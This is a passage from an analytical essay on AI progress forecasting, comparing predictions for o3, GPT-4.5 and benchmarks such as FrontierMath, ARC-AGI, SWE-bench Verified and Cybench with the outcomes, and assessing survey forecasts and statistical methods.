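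The gains were uneven. o1 scored 94.8% on MATH, up from 60.3% for GPT-4o, but only 90.8% on MMLU, which depends more on knowledge, up from 88.0%. People who compared answers from GPT-4o and o1-preview, an early version of o1, preferred o1-preview by a wide margin for coding and mathematics but not for some writing tasks.

### What a pretraining forecast leaves out

The three AIME results for o1, 74%, 83% and 93%, came from the same model. On a chart with pretraining compute along the horizontal axis, they would lie on a single vertical line, and no curve through earlier models could explain the 19-point spread. Reinforcement learning causes the same problem because it uses training compute without changing a model's pretraining compute.

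Suppose a score depends on pretraining compute, reinforcement learning and test-time compute, and a forecaster has data on 50 models that were trained with little reinforcement learning and answered immediately. The data can show only the effect of pretraining, because the other two inputs hardly vary. Another 50 models of the same kind would not help. The forecaster's error bars would not reveal the problem either, since they reflect how far past models lie from the fitted line, and that distance may be small. *o1 a technical primer* makes a related distinction between the original scaling laws, which describe how training compute improves predictions, and the new ones, which describe how compute at answering time improves decisions.

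Plotting scores against release dates avoids the need to measure each input, but a new input changes the trend only after models that use it have been released. Other evidence was available earlier. Majority voting had raised Minerva's score on MATH by 17 points in 2022. In September 2024, OpenAI published charts in which o1's AIME accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of both reinforcement learning compute and test-time compute. Readers could infer from these charts that a model with more of both would do better, but not how soon OpenAI would build one.

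### o3's scores and what they cost

| Benchmark | Earlier score | o3, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | 2% (best of six models) | about 24% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% (Amazon's coding agent) | 71.7% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 5% (GPT-4o), 18% (o1-preview) | 75.7% at about $26 a task, 87.5% at about $4,560 a task |

ARC-AGI-1 is a set of puzzles that François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, designed to resist memorization. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of small coloured grids. The solver has to work out the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. Chollet has estimated that the average person scores about 85%.

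The two ARC-AGI scores came from the same model with different amounts of test-time compute. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), the low-compute setting used six attempts per puzzle and the high-compute setting used 1,024. Both settings used about 56,000 tokens per attempt, so the extra compute went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using 172 times the compute raised the score by 11.8 points. With six attempts, o3 already had most of its lead over earlier models.

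The dollar figures are less certain than the token counts because OpenAI had not set a price for o3. *OpenAI o3 breakthrough high score on ARC-AGI-PUB* (Willison, 2024) gives the original figure as $6,677 for 400 public puzzles in the cheaper setting, or about $17 each. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs the benchmark, later changed the assumed price twice, first to o1-pro's price and then to o3-pro's, which was $80 per million tokens. At any of these prices, o3 cost more per puzzle than a person, whom ARC Prize could pay about $5.

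OpenAI had also trained the model on 75% of the benchmark's public training puzzles. The test puzzles were different and not public, so the result still has some value, but ARC Prize had not tested a version without that training and could not say how much it had helped.

The o3 released to customers in April 2025 was a different model. It scored 41% on ARC-AGI-1 at low compute and 53% at medium compute, according to The Decoder, and under 3% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. Dataconomy (2025) reported that the released model scored about 10% on FrontierMath in Epoch AI's own test. OpenAI's research chief, Mark Chen, had said that the December score of more than 25% used aggressive test-time compute settings. Glazer, Epoch AI's lead mathematician, commented on LessWrong that the higher score might reflect some mix of extreme compute, tools and voting, and that no public version of the model could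 reach it.

Another reason for caution about the December figure was that OpenAI had paid for 300 FrontierMath problems and had access to the solutions to most of them. That does not show that OpenAI trained on them, but outsiders had to take more on trust than they would with an independent test.

A forecaster who was asked in November 2024 to predict "o3's score on FrontierMath" could therefore have been right with either 10% or 25%. The jump was real either way, since even the lower score was five times the previous best. By the end of 2025, the record had passed 40%.

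### What the makers of the benchmarks had expected

*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) announced the benchmark of the same name on 8 November. Six leading models, including o1-preview, scored 2% or less even though they could run code and check their work. The Fields medalist Terence Tao thought the hardest problems would "resist AIs for several years at least" (quoted in *We are in a new paradigm of AI progress*). Three Fields medalists and an olympiad expert expected the hardest problems to take AI several years, according to Epoch AI's *2024 Impact Report*.

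OpenAI announced its 25% score six weeks after the benchmark came out. Jaime Sevilla, the director of Epoch AI, said the result was far better than his team had expected so soon. Buck Shlegeris, who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had expected a score that high to take more than a year.

This was a worse miss for Epoch AI than for the mathematicians, who had been talking about the hardest problems. The benchmark also contains much easier ones, so a model could solve a quarter of it without solving any that Tao had in mind. But the surprise then led to overestimates. *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, by an employee of the European AI Office, describes asking Glazer about the score the next day. Glazer was shocked too, and expected o3 to win gold easily at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Once o3-mini, a smaller model in the series, was available to try,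 the employee concluded that they had both read too much into the score.

In a separate article written before o3, Epoch AI discussed with the same four experts how AI might overcome the shortage of training data for research mathematics. They suggested recording mathematicians as they corrected a model's mistakes, and using proof-checking software to generate data. None of them mentioned training models' reasoning by reinforcement learning, as OpenAI had done with o1. Epoch AI raised that possibility itself and wrote that nobody knew yet whether it would be enough.

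In June 2024, in *Francois Chollet — Why the biggest AI models can't solve simple puzzles*, Patel asked Chollet, who created ARC-AGI, whether the biggest language model could reach 80% on the benchmark within a year. Chollet was "pretty skeptical" but did not rule it out. He argued that language models fetch memorized solutions and cannot adapt to a new puzzle as they work on it. The best entry at the time, by Jack Cole, scored 35% by retraining a small model on each test puzzle, and would have scored 1% or 2% without that step.

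Dwarkesh Patel, the podcast's host, replied that people who believed in scaling agreed that something like this was missing, but thought developers could add it fairly easily to a large model, perhaps through reinforcement learning. Chollet answered that it was "the important part", not a detail. The two sides disagreed about how hard it would be to add, and the believers in scaling did better on that question, since o3 passed 80% in six months.

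Chollet and his colleagues at ARC Prize published *OpenAI o1 Results on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024) the day after o1 came out. In their tests, o1-preview scored 18%, not far above Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which scored 14% and worked about ten times faster. They noticed that accuracy rose linearly with the logarithm of test-time compute, and that Ryan Greenblatt had found the same pattern with GPT-4o. Greenblatt had reached 43% by having the model write 2,048 programs per puzzle and keeping those that reproduced the examples, but they estimated that beating the benchmark this way would take over 100 million programs per puzzle. They still expected models like o1 to struggle with problems that needed new reasoning.

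The calculation held the quality of each attempt fixed. Over the next three months, OpenAI produced a model that made much better individual attempts and needed six of them.

In late October, Knoop and Chollet (2024) still argued in *How to Beat ARC-AGI by Combining Deep Learning and Program Synthesis* that a solution would need program search as well as deep learning. On 5 December, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2024) described the benchmark in *ARC Prize 2024* as unbeaten after five years. OpenAI announced o3 fifteen days later.

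After the result, ARC Prize argued that o3 was in effect searching over programs written in ordinary language, with a neural network guiding the search. If so, ARC's makers had been right about what was needed and wrong only about when it would come. This account is plausible, but ARC Prize admitted that it could only speculate about how o3 worked. It also noted that o3 wrote its "programs" in words and could not run them, unlike the systems Chollet had described earlier. ARC's makers therefore deserve only limited credit for predicting o3, since their theory was flexible enough to cover both kinds of system.

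ARC Prize did better with its next forecast. It expected o3 to score below 30% on ARC-AGI-2, and the released version scored far below that.

### GPT-4.5: ten times the compute

In February 2025 OpenAI released GPT‑4.5, which tested the older approach of scaling up pretraining. *Introducing GPT‑4.5* (2025) described it as OpenAI's largest model yet and a step forward in that approach. The model did not reason at length before answering. Interconnects' *GPT-4.5* estimated its training compute at about ten times GPT-4's, based on a guess that it had five times the parameters and twice the training data. OpenAI published neither figure.

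Expectations for GPT-4.5 had been high, but one critic called it "a nothing burger". Two former OpenAI employees told Fortune (2025) that the company had meant to call the model GPT-5, but that it never showed the across-the-board improvement the name would have implied. *OpenAI's GPT-4.5 Goes Big* quotes OpenAI as saying that every new order of magnitude of compute brings "novel capabilities". That remark also suggested something more striking than what users got.

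The benchmark scores below come from Helicone's *GPT 4.5 Released*, and the last row from the Epoch Capabilities Index.

| Test | GPT-4o | GPT-4.5 | o3-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA (graduate-level science questions) | 53.6% | 71.4% | 79.7% |
| AIME 2024 | 9.3% | 36.7% | 87.3% |
| MMMLU (MMLU in other languages) | 81.5% | 85.1% | 81.1% |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | 129.8 | 137.2 | 141.0 |

GPT-4.5 improved on GPT-4o in every area and scored four times as high on AIME. It looked disappointing mainly because a small reasoning model released a month earlier did much better on science and mathematics, and because it was expensive. GPT-4.5 cost $75 per million input tokens and $150 per million output tokens. Interconnects pointed out that the two improvements OpenAI emphasized, fewer false statements and more emotional intelligence, were hard for users to notice.

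GPT-4.5 fell short of people's hopes, but nothing public shows that it fell short of the scaling laws. Those laws predict loss, and on OpenAI's chart of loss, GPT-4.5 was the only model that clearly improved during the flat years. OpenAI published no forecast for the model's loss or benchmark scores, so outsiders cannot tell whether it missed one.

The hopes, on the other hand, rested on a poor comparison with the jump from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Epoch AI's impact report describes a roughly 10,000-fold increase in training compute from GPT-2 to GPT-4, an average of a hundredfold for each full version number. A tenfold increase is half of that on a logarithmic scale, so "4.5" was about the right name, and the compute would support only half as large an advance.

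The index suggests the same. GPT-4 Turbo had the record score in April 2024, 127.3. If the best score had kept rising at the pace Epoch AI estimates for the previous two years, it would have been about 135 when GPT-4.5 came out. GPT-4.5 scored 137, only slightly above that trend, but o1 had already scored 142 two months earlier.

### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* tries to measure the change. From 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025, it kept the 17 that set a new record on the index when they came out. It then fitted two connected straight lines to those records, tried 5,000 possible dates for the bend, and chose the date that gave the smallest squared error.

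The record rose by 8.3 points a year before the bend on 8 April 2024 and by 15.5 points a year after it, or 1.85 times as fast. When Epoch AI repeated the analysis on randomly resampled data, 90% of the estimates for the speed-up lay between 1.3 and 3.1. Two lines fitted better than one, after a penalty for the extra parameters, in 80% or 90% of the resamples, depending on the penalty. Seventeen data points are not many, but METR's time horizons, which come from different tasks, also began growing about 40% faster around October 2024.

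However, the estimated bend came five months before OpenAI announced o1, and its 90% range, from March 2023 to August 2024, ends before o1 came out. The method may have placed the bend too early. Its two lines have to meet, so they cannot represent a sudden jump, and the closest they can get is to start the steeper line early. In an April 2026 follow-up, Epoch AI removed that restriction and compared eight kinds of curve by how well they predicted later data. The best overall was a pair of separate lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. In that fit, reasoning models had both a one-off jump and a trend two to three times as steep. Several other accelerating curves did nearly as well, so the exact rate remained uncertain.

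The record had also barely risen in the year before the bend, from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 127.3 for GPT-4 Turbo. That slow year accounts for part of the contrast with the faster years after it.

A more basic objection is that equal gains on the index may not be equal improvements in capability. *General capability* compares the index to IQ, where nobody can show that going from 85 to 100 is the same amount of improvement as going from 115 to 130. The spacing of the points depends on assumptions in the statistical model, and different assumptions could stretch or compress the top of the scale. The objection is sound, so "almost twice as fast" should not be taken as a statement about intelligence. The objection applies less to the time horizon, which is measured in hours of human work.

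Epoch AI also cautions that the measures showing faster progress mostly cover mathematics and programming, where computers can check answers and developers can apply reinforcement learning most easily. Progress on other kinds of work may not have sped up as much.

### The choice in early 2025

At the beginning of 2025, forecasters had only part of this evidence. About four records had been set on the index since the bend, and the two highest belonged to a single model series from one company. Forecasters had to decide whether to extend the faster trend or expect a return to the slower one.

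The case for a return was reasonable. Popst, commenting later on the Alignment Forum, argued that developers might be getting a temporary boost from compute-intensive methods that had started at a very low level. Suppose reinforcement learning takes 1% of a model's training compute. Increasing it tenfold adds only 9% to the total. A second tenfold increase brings the total to about twice the original, and a third to about eleven times. After the first two increases, reinforcement learning can grow only as fast as the whole budget, so progress should slow unless the methods improve.

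The argument for extending the trend was that the first two increases were still to come. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that o3 meant progress would be faster in 2025 than in 2024, as 80,000 Hours' *What happened with AI in 2024?* noted at the time.

Benjamin Todd, who writes about AI, explains in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) why his early forecasts were too slow. In early 2025 he was unsure whether the slower or the faster trend would hold, and often put his forecasts halfway between them. Progress then followed the faster one, which he considers a major reason for the error. He also gave too little weight to the chance of a further speed-up.

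Forecasting a rate midway between the slower and faster ones was reasonable, and on Epoch AI's index it would have worked for the first year. Starting from o1's score of 142.3 in December 2024, the slower rate gives 150 by 18 November 2025, when Google released Gemini 3 Pro, and the faster rate gives 156.5. Gemini 3 Pro scored 154.0, close to the midpoint. Epoch AI's uncertainty range for that score, 151.5 to 158.4, includes the faster projection and excludes the slower one. o1 was probably above the trend line at its release, so a forecast that started from its score began too high and needed a lower rate to compensate.

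Todd's other mistake was thinking of benchmark scores in percentage points. At low scores, a rise from 2% to 4% can represent as much progress as one from 10% to 20%. A forecaster who saw FrontierMath go from 2% to 4% and expected two more points the next year would be assuming a sharp slowdown without realizing it.

### Has the new input become predictable?

OpenAI's charts for o1 suggested that gains from additional compute might be predictable. If accuracy rises in a straight line with the logarithm of compute, each equal gain requires multiplying compute by the same factor, and a developer can use the chart to estimate how much compute the next gain will take. But accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so the line must eventually flatten, and the charts could not show where.

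Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, addressed the flattening directly. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the pass rate:

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

R₀ is the pass rate before reinforcement learning, C is the compute spent on it, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain, and B controls how steeply the pass rate rises. The researchers found this form more stable than the power laws used for pretraining. They left roughly the first 1,500 GPU-hours (hours of work by one chip) out of their fits. The study took more than 400,000 GPU-hours in total, according to *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey.

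The formula separates how quickly a training method improves from how high its performance can go. Early in training, a method that learns quickly but has a low ceiling can look better than one that learns slowly and ends higher. Early results are a poor guide to the ceiling, as the two invented curves below show. Both start at 30% with B = 1. One has a ceiling of 60% and a C_mid of 10,000 GPU-hours, and the other has a ceiling of 90% and a C_mid of 20,000.

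| GPU-hours | Ceiling of 60% | Ceiling of 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 32.7% | 32.9% |
| 2,000 | 35.0% | 35.5% |
| 10,000 | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| 100,000 | 57.3% | 80.0% |

The curves are half a point apart at 2,000 GPU-hours, a gap that ordinary noise would hide, but almost 23 points apart at 100,000. A forecast is reliable only if the fit includes runs long enough for the curve to start bending.

*How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that most training runs never reach the plateau, which appears only at a late stage that few teams can afford. Several groups have therefore gone back to fitting a straight line against the logarithm of compute, which approximates the middle of the S-curve. The line and the S-curve both fitted the observed results almost perfectly. Their predictions were very reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute used in the fit, but more erratic for coding and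 planning, where training was noisier.

A factor of two is a very short extrapolation. OpenAI extrapolated by a factor of at least 1,000 to forecast GPT-4's pass rate, and Meta extrapolated by a factor of 3,800 for Llama 3. Khatri and colleagues also measured pass rates on held-out problems of the same kind as the training problems. A developer can use their curve to check whether a run is going well, but to predict a FrontierMath score, the developer would need to know how far skill on the training problems carries over to much harder ones.

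The curve also applies only to one model and one training method. In the same study, a larger model needed only a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute to match the final performance of a model with 8 billion parameters, and then surpassed it. To forecast the performance of a company's next reasoning model, outsiders would need to know its size, training method and reinforcement learning budget, and companies rarely publish any of these.

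## Benchmark forecasts for the end of 2025

Two forecasts from the months around o3's announcement cover three of the same benchmarks and almost the same date. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments to the public, surveyed 421 people about the best scores models would reach by 31 December 2025. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) used a statistical model to predict scores for January 2026. The two forecasts were within a point of each other on SWE-bench Verified, where both were too high, and within four points on Cybench, where both were too low.

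### Who answered the survey

*AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) reports that the survey was open from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. Most respondents found it through AI Digest's newsletter and posts on X, so they were not a cross-section of AI researchers. According to Epoch AI, which analysed the results with the organizers, 73% reported some professional or academic experience in AI, but four-fifths of those had five years or less. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2030. Three-quarters saw more than a 10% chance that such machines would lead to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

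The group's benchmark forecasts were not consistently too high, although people with these views could easily have overestimated progress on everything. Respondents who expected such machines by 2030 tended to predict higher scores than the rest and were slightly less accurate, but the difference in accuracy was small enough to be due to chance.

Each person gave a median, and the survey's forecast is the median of those medians. OpenAI announced o3 while the survey was open. Of the 413 people on the final leaderboard, 138 answered before the announcement and 275 after it, according to *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* by AI Futures Project, a research group that ran the survey with AI Digest. The combined median therefore mixes two groups with different information.

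### From release date to benchmark score

Pimpale and colleagues set out to predict the score of the best agent at a given date. An agent is a model combined with software (scaffolding) that lets it run commands and work through many steps. They considered six methods, each of which starts from either a model's release date or the logarithm of its pretraining compute and gets from there to a benchmark score in one of three ways.

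The direct method fits a sigmoid from date or compute to the benchmark score. The other two first predict a measure of general ability from date or compute, then predict the score from that measure. One measure is the first principal component of a table of benchmark results, a weighted sum of each model's scores that captures as much of the variation between models as a single number can. Earlier work found that it explained about 80% of the variation. The other is a model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and vote for the better one. The ratings work like Elo ratings in chess, where a 100-point lead means the stronger side should win about 64% of the time.

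The two-step routes combine a straight line and a sigmoid, as Meta did for Llama 3, with general ability in place of task loss. If t is the release date and R the rating, the simplest version is

R = a + bt

score = 1/(1 + e^(−k(R − m)))

where b is the yearly rise in the best rating, m is the rating at which an agent solves half the tasks, and k controls how steeply the score rises. Suppose the best rating is now 1,300 and rises by 100 points a year, with m = 1,320 and k = 0.02. The score is 40% now, 83% in a year and 97% in two. If the rating rises by only 80 points in the first year, the score is 77% instead of 83%.

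The two-step routes make better use of scarce data. Few models have results on agent benchmarks, but many have a release date and a rating, so the straight line can be fitted to far more models than the sigmoid. Pimpale and colleagues backtested all six routes on 38 models and six benchmarks from the Open LLM Leaderboard. They chose the route from release date to Arena rating to benchmark score, partly because of the backtest results and partly because companies rarely publish their training compute.

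The backtest supports that choice only indirectly. The leaderboard mostly tests how well models answer questions, while SWE-bench Verified, Cybench and RE-Bench require agents to carry out long tasks. The backtest's errors on the leaderboard therefore could not show how much an agent's score would rise with better scaffolding.

To account for scaffolding, Pimpale and colleagues made separate forecasts for low and high elicitation. For SWE-bench Verified, the low-elicitation forecast used 17 models that they had tested with their own simple scaffold, and the high-elicitation forecast used the best publicly reported scores. The two forecasts for January 2026 were 54% and 87%, so assuming more effort on the agent raised the forecast by 33 points. The difference on Cybench was only 11 points, probably because few people had tried to optimize agents for it. They made only a low-elicitation forecast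 for RE-Bench because METR had put little effort into elicitation when it tested models.

| Benchmark | Baseline in the survey | Survey median | Statistical forecast, low elicitation | Statistical forecast, high elicitation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 55.0% | 88% | 54% | 87% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | 35% | 62% | 55% | 66% | 82% |
| RE-Bench | 0.60 | 1.1 | 0.73 | none | 1.13 |
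| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | none | none | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | none | none | 40.7% |

The survey asked for the best reported score, so the high-elicitation forecasts are the fair comparison. The baselines are from before o3. OSWorld is a set of about 360 everyday computer tasks, such as adding page numbers to a document. The statistical forecast did not cover it.

### Why both forecasts were too low on Cybench

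The survey's largest benchmark miss was on Cybench, where the outcome was 20 points above the median forecast. Epoch AI read the explanations that a few dozen respondents had written and found two main reasons for the low forecasts. Some respondents wrote that the tasks were hard, but did not extend the existing trend in scores. Others expected companies to avoid reporting high scores, because a model that does well in hacking competitions attracts scrutiny.

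Companies were quite willing to report their Cybench results. Anthropic described a "striking improvement" on the benchmark from Claude Sonnet 4.5. The 82% score also came from Anthropic, whose Claude Opus 4.5 solved 32 of the 39 tasks the company had reimplemented, according to Planned Obsolescence.

The survey contributed to the forecast error by understating the existing record. It listed the record as 35%, but the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured 45% with o1, which Binksmith and colleagues did not know at the time. The median respondent expected a rise of 27 points. The same rise from 45% would have produced a forecast of 72% and halved the error.

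Extending the trend would not have solved the problem either. Pimpale and colleagues did that and still predicted only 66%. Apart from one high-elicitation result that used o1, they had fitted their curves to models that did not use heavy test-time compute for long reasoning. They listed this as a limitation, and some of them thought it made the forecasts too conservative.

Using Arena ratings may have made the omission worse. The sigmoid assumes that models with the same rating will score about the same on a benchmark. But reinforcement learning improves coding and other checkable work more than it improves the everyday answers people vote on. A reasoning model could therefore solve many more hacking tasks than an older model with a similar rating, and a curve fitted to older models would underestimate its score.

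The forecast of when agents would reach 90% on Cybench was also clearly too late. The central estimate for high elicitation was December 2026, with a 95% interval from April 2026 to April 2029. In April 2026, R&D World's *Claude Mythos leads 17 of 18 benchmarks Anthropic measured* listed a score of 100% for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and marked the benchmark as saturated. By then Anthropic had cut the test to 35 tasks, so the scores are not strictly comparable.

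### The overshoot on SWE-bench Verified

On SWE-bench Verified, the survey's respondents expected a score of 88%, but the best agent reached 80.9%. Some respondents argued that reasoning models would be especially good at the benchmark's coding problems. Others pointed out that companies optimize for the benchmark because they feature it prominently in their announcements. Respondents also argued that scores were already on the steep part of the S-curve, where benchmarks usually saturate quickly, and many forecasts were therefore close to 90%.

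That last argument relied on o3's reported 71.7%. Binksmith and colleagues did not count this score as a record because they understood it to be the best of five attempts at each problem. The survey counted only single attempts, since a working programmer cannot normally test several fixes against hidden tests and submit the one that passes. By May 2025, the best eligible score was still about 70%, so respondents who started from 71.7% had credited the models with several months of progress they had not yet made.

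The scenario *AI 2027* made a similar error. It predicted a score of 85% by mid-2025, but the best score was 74.5%, as AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* acknowledges.

Flaws in the benchmark are another possible explanation. In February 2026, OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* reported an audit of 138 problems that o3 had not solved consistently in 64 runs. At least six experienced engineers reviewed each problem. The audit found serious faults in 59.4% of the problems, usually tests that required a particular implementation or checked for features missing from the description. In one case, the tests imported a function by a name that appeared nowhere in the problem, so a correct fix that used another name would fail.

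About 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, are faulty. An agent that solved all the others and none of these would score just under 84%. A score of 80.9% would then be close to the practical maximum, and a forecast of 88% would be too high however good the models became.

Epoch AI doubted that flaws in the problems had capped the scores. It cited estimates that only 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty, and noted that the models it had tested had together solved 87%. Later results support Epoch AI's view. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *Claude Mythos system card preview* compares the 80.8% scored by Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with the 93.9% scored by Mythos Preview in April. Mythos Preview therefore failed only about 30 problems, so it must have passed at least 50 of the 82 that OpenAI's reviewers considered faulty.

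An agent can pass a faulty test by guessing what it requires or remembering the original fix. OpenAI found that GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash could all reproduce details of some problems or their solutions from memory. The faulty tests therefore made high scores harder to reach but did not put a firm limit on them. They probably explain some of the slowdown in late 2025, when the record took six months to rise from 74.9% to 80.9%.

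### How a model without test-time compute came out too high

Leaving out test-time compute should have made the statistical forecast too low, as it did on Cybench. On SWE-bench Verified, at least two other errors pushed the forecast up.

One probably came from elicitation. During 2024, developers raised scores on this popular benchmark by improving scaffolding as well as models, but the high-elicitation curve counts the whole gain as model improvement. Extending it assumes that scaffolding will keep adding as much as before, yet further gains are harder to find once developers have fixed the obvious weaknesses in their agents. Developers had done much less of this work on Cybench, so its curve included less of the one-off gain.

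The curve also made no allowance for faulty problems. Its central estimate for reaching 90% was March 2026, two months after the date for which it forecast 87%, so it did not level off in the low 80s. These explanations fit the published results, but nobody appears to have tested them by refitting the model.

The central estimate for when a model would pass 90% was nevertheless only about a month early. Mythos Preview passed that score in the first week of April 2026, well inside the 95% interval of October 2025 to September 2027. The record had hardly moved since late 2025, and Mythos Preview raised it by 13 points. When progress comes in jumps like this, a smooth curve can be several points wrong on a particular day and still give a good estimate of when models will pass a threshold.

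### FrontierMath, RE-Bench and OSWorld

The survey's FrontierMath forecast was 40%, and the outcome was 40.7%, but the forecast combined answers from two groups, neither of which was close. The median of the people who answered before o3's announcement was about 30 points too low, and o3's reported 24% had exceeded it before 2025 began. The people who answered afterwards were about 10 points too high. If the survey had opened three weeks later, its median would probably have been around 50%.

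Epoch AI's analyst made the same mistake as the later group, predicting in May 2025 that the best score would clearly exceed 50% and considering 75% reasonable. About a quarter of the problems are at undergraduate level and half at graduate level, so a model that could do most graduate-level mathematics seemed likely to score near 75%. But the difficulty levels did not predict well which problems models could solve, partly because a model can sometimes guess an answer from an informal argument. The analyst also attributed the error to giving too much weight to o3's sudden jump.

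Part of that jump came from a change of tester. OpenAI measured the 24% itself, but the outcome was decided by Epoch AI's tests, in which o3 scored at most 18.7%. Anyone who extrapolated from 24% therefore started about five points too high.

The RE-Bench forecast of 1.1 was also very close to the outcome of 1.13. A score of 0 matches the starting code, and a score of 1 matches an expert's reference solution. The median human expert had scored 0.66 in eight hours, so respondents were predicting that models would go from slightly below that level to far above it in a year. However, the outcome is Gemini 3 Pro's score on only five of the seven tasks, and nobody had tested Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2, which might have done better.

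A few respondents forecast impossibly high RE-Bench scores. Their forecasts exceeded 1.82, the average of the estimated maximum scores for the seven tasks. Epoch AI suspects that they had not considered this limit.

The statistical forecast of 0.73 for RE-Bench was much too low, though it was for agents with little elicitation, while the survey's question was about the best score. Pimpale and colleagues were at least appropriately unsure. They expected models to reach 1.0 around December 2026, with a 95% interval from August 2025 to May 2033. Models reached that score about a year before the central date, within the interval, but a range of almost eight years is little help for planning.

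On OSWorld, respondents who predicted high scores tended to see the obstacles as engineering problems that more effort would remove. Those who predicted low scores thought the tasks required a model to interpret images of the screen, which was difficult for language models. Epoch AI considers the second argument overstated, because agents can do much of OSWorld through text commands.

Epoch AI first called the forecast of 60% fairly close, when it believed the outcome was 66.3%. It later corrected the outcome to 72.6%, so the forecast was almost 13 points too low, a larger error than the one on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark's maintainers had altered most of the tasks in July 2025, and about a tenth of the tasks depend on live websites. Some of the 13 points may therefore reflect easier or clearer tasks rather than better agents, but the published scores are not enough to separate the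 two effects.

### Revenue and usefulness

The survey also asked about OpenAI's ratings of its models' risks, public concern about AI and the combined annualized revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI. Annualized revenue is one month's revenue multiplied by 12. The median revenue forecast for the end of 2025 was $16 billion, and the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

An outdated baseline again explains part of the error. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which used OpenAI's revenue from August 2024. The figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median respondent expected revenue to multiply by 3.4, which would have given about $22 billion from the correct starting point. The baseline therefore accounts for roughly $6 billion of the $14 billion error. The rest arose because revenue grew faster than expected, multiplying by almost 4.8.

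Some respondents may have forecast revenue for the whole of 2025, which would be lower than annualized revenue. Of the 33 who explained their answers, nine clearly referred to annualized revenue and two to the full year, while the others were vague. Ajeya Cotra, who came third in the survey, misread the question but explains in Planned Obsolescence that this did not affect the resulting forecast of $17 billion, which came from multiplying the survey's baseline by a growth factor. Cotra's forecasts were too high on most of the benchmarks and far too low on revenue.

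Customers increased their spending faster than even this unusually bullish group had expected. That fits poorly with the common view, which Epoch AI quotes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, that models become more impressive as fast as people with short timelines predict, but more useful only as fast as people with long timelines predict. There are good reasons to expect usefulness to lag, since RE-Bench tasks are self-contained and give quick feedback, while real AI research involves enormous codebases and many jobs running at once.

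Revenue is also an imperfect measure of usefulness. It can rise because more companies hear about a product or approve its purchase, even if the models stay the same. It can also rise sharply after a small improvement in reliability. An agent that gets each step right 80% of the time completes a five-step job in 33% of attempts, while one that is right 90% of the time completes it in 59%. A customer might pay nothing for the first agent and a good deal for the second. The survey cannot show which of these effects mattered most. Its respondents forecast benchmark scores fairly well but still misjudged by half what customers would spend.

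Respondents overestimated at least one social effect of AI, the share of Americans who would name technology as the country's most important problem. They expected 2%, and the outcome was about 0.6%.

### Were the intervals wide enough?

Respondents could add an 80% interval to each forecast, and about four in ten did so for the benchmarks. The outcome fell inside 87% of the intervals for RE-Bench, 87% for SWE-bench Verified, 86% for OSWorld, 77% for FrontierMath and 70% for Cybench, an average of 81%, compared with 58% for revenue.

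The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini (2025) found much greater overconfidence among readers of his website. In late 2024 he asked them 30 questions about AI in 2027 and 2030, and requested intervals that they were 90% sure would contain the answers. One question was about the share of human participants that the best AI system would beat in a recognized programming contest. No value fell inside more than half of the intervals for that question, so at least half of the readers will be wrong whatever happens in 2027.

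Suppose three people answer 40–60%, 65–80% and 90–99%. At most one of these ranges can contain the outcome, though each looks reasonable alone. Any of them could have been certain of including it by answering 0–100%. Carlini saw the same overconfidence across all his questions, among people who expected very rapid progress and people who expected almost none.

Some of Carlini's readers seem to have been working from old information. They put the upper end of their range for the programming contest below 50%, when o1 could probably already beat half the contestants in some contests. AI Digest had shown its respondents recent scores and human results beside each benchmark question, which may be why their benchmark intervals contained the outcome much more often. The AI Digest respondents had also chosen to give an interval, so they may have been more careful than average.

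## Benchmark forecasts for the end of 2026

In June 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute, which had run the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, began surveying a group it had chosen much more carefully than AI Digest's self-selected respondents. Models passed the group's typical forecasts for the end of 2026 in both mathematics and programming about a year early.

### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

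*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the group, known as LEAP, which has 339 experts. Superforecasters and members of the public answer the same questions. The organizers looked for experts policymakers would be likely to consult: highly cited computer scientists, economists who study technology, staff at AI companies and researchers at policy institutes.

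The organizers' lists held about 4,000 names, and 280 of those people (7%) completed at least one survey. Others joined on the recommendation of someone already invited. With so low a response rate, the people who answered could easily differ from those who didn't, so the organizers reweighted the answers to match the original lists. The main results stayed the same. But reweighting can correct only for characteristics the organizers could observe, and they couldn't observe how fast the people who never replied expected AI to improve.

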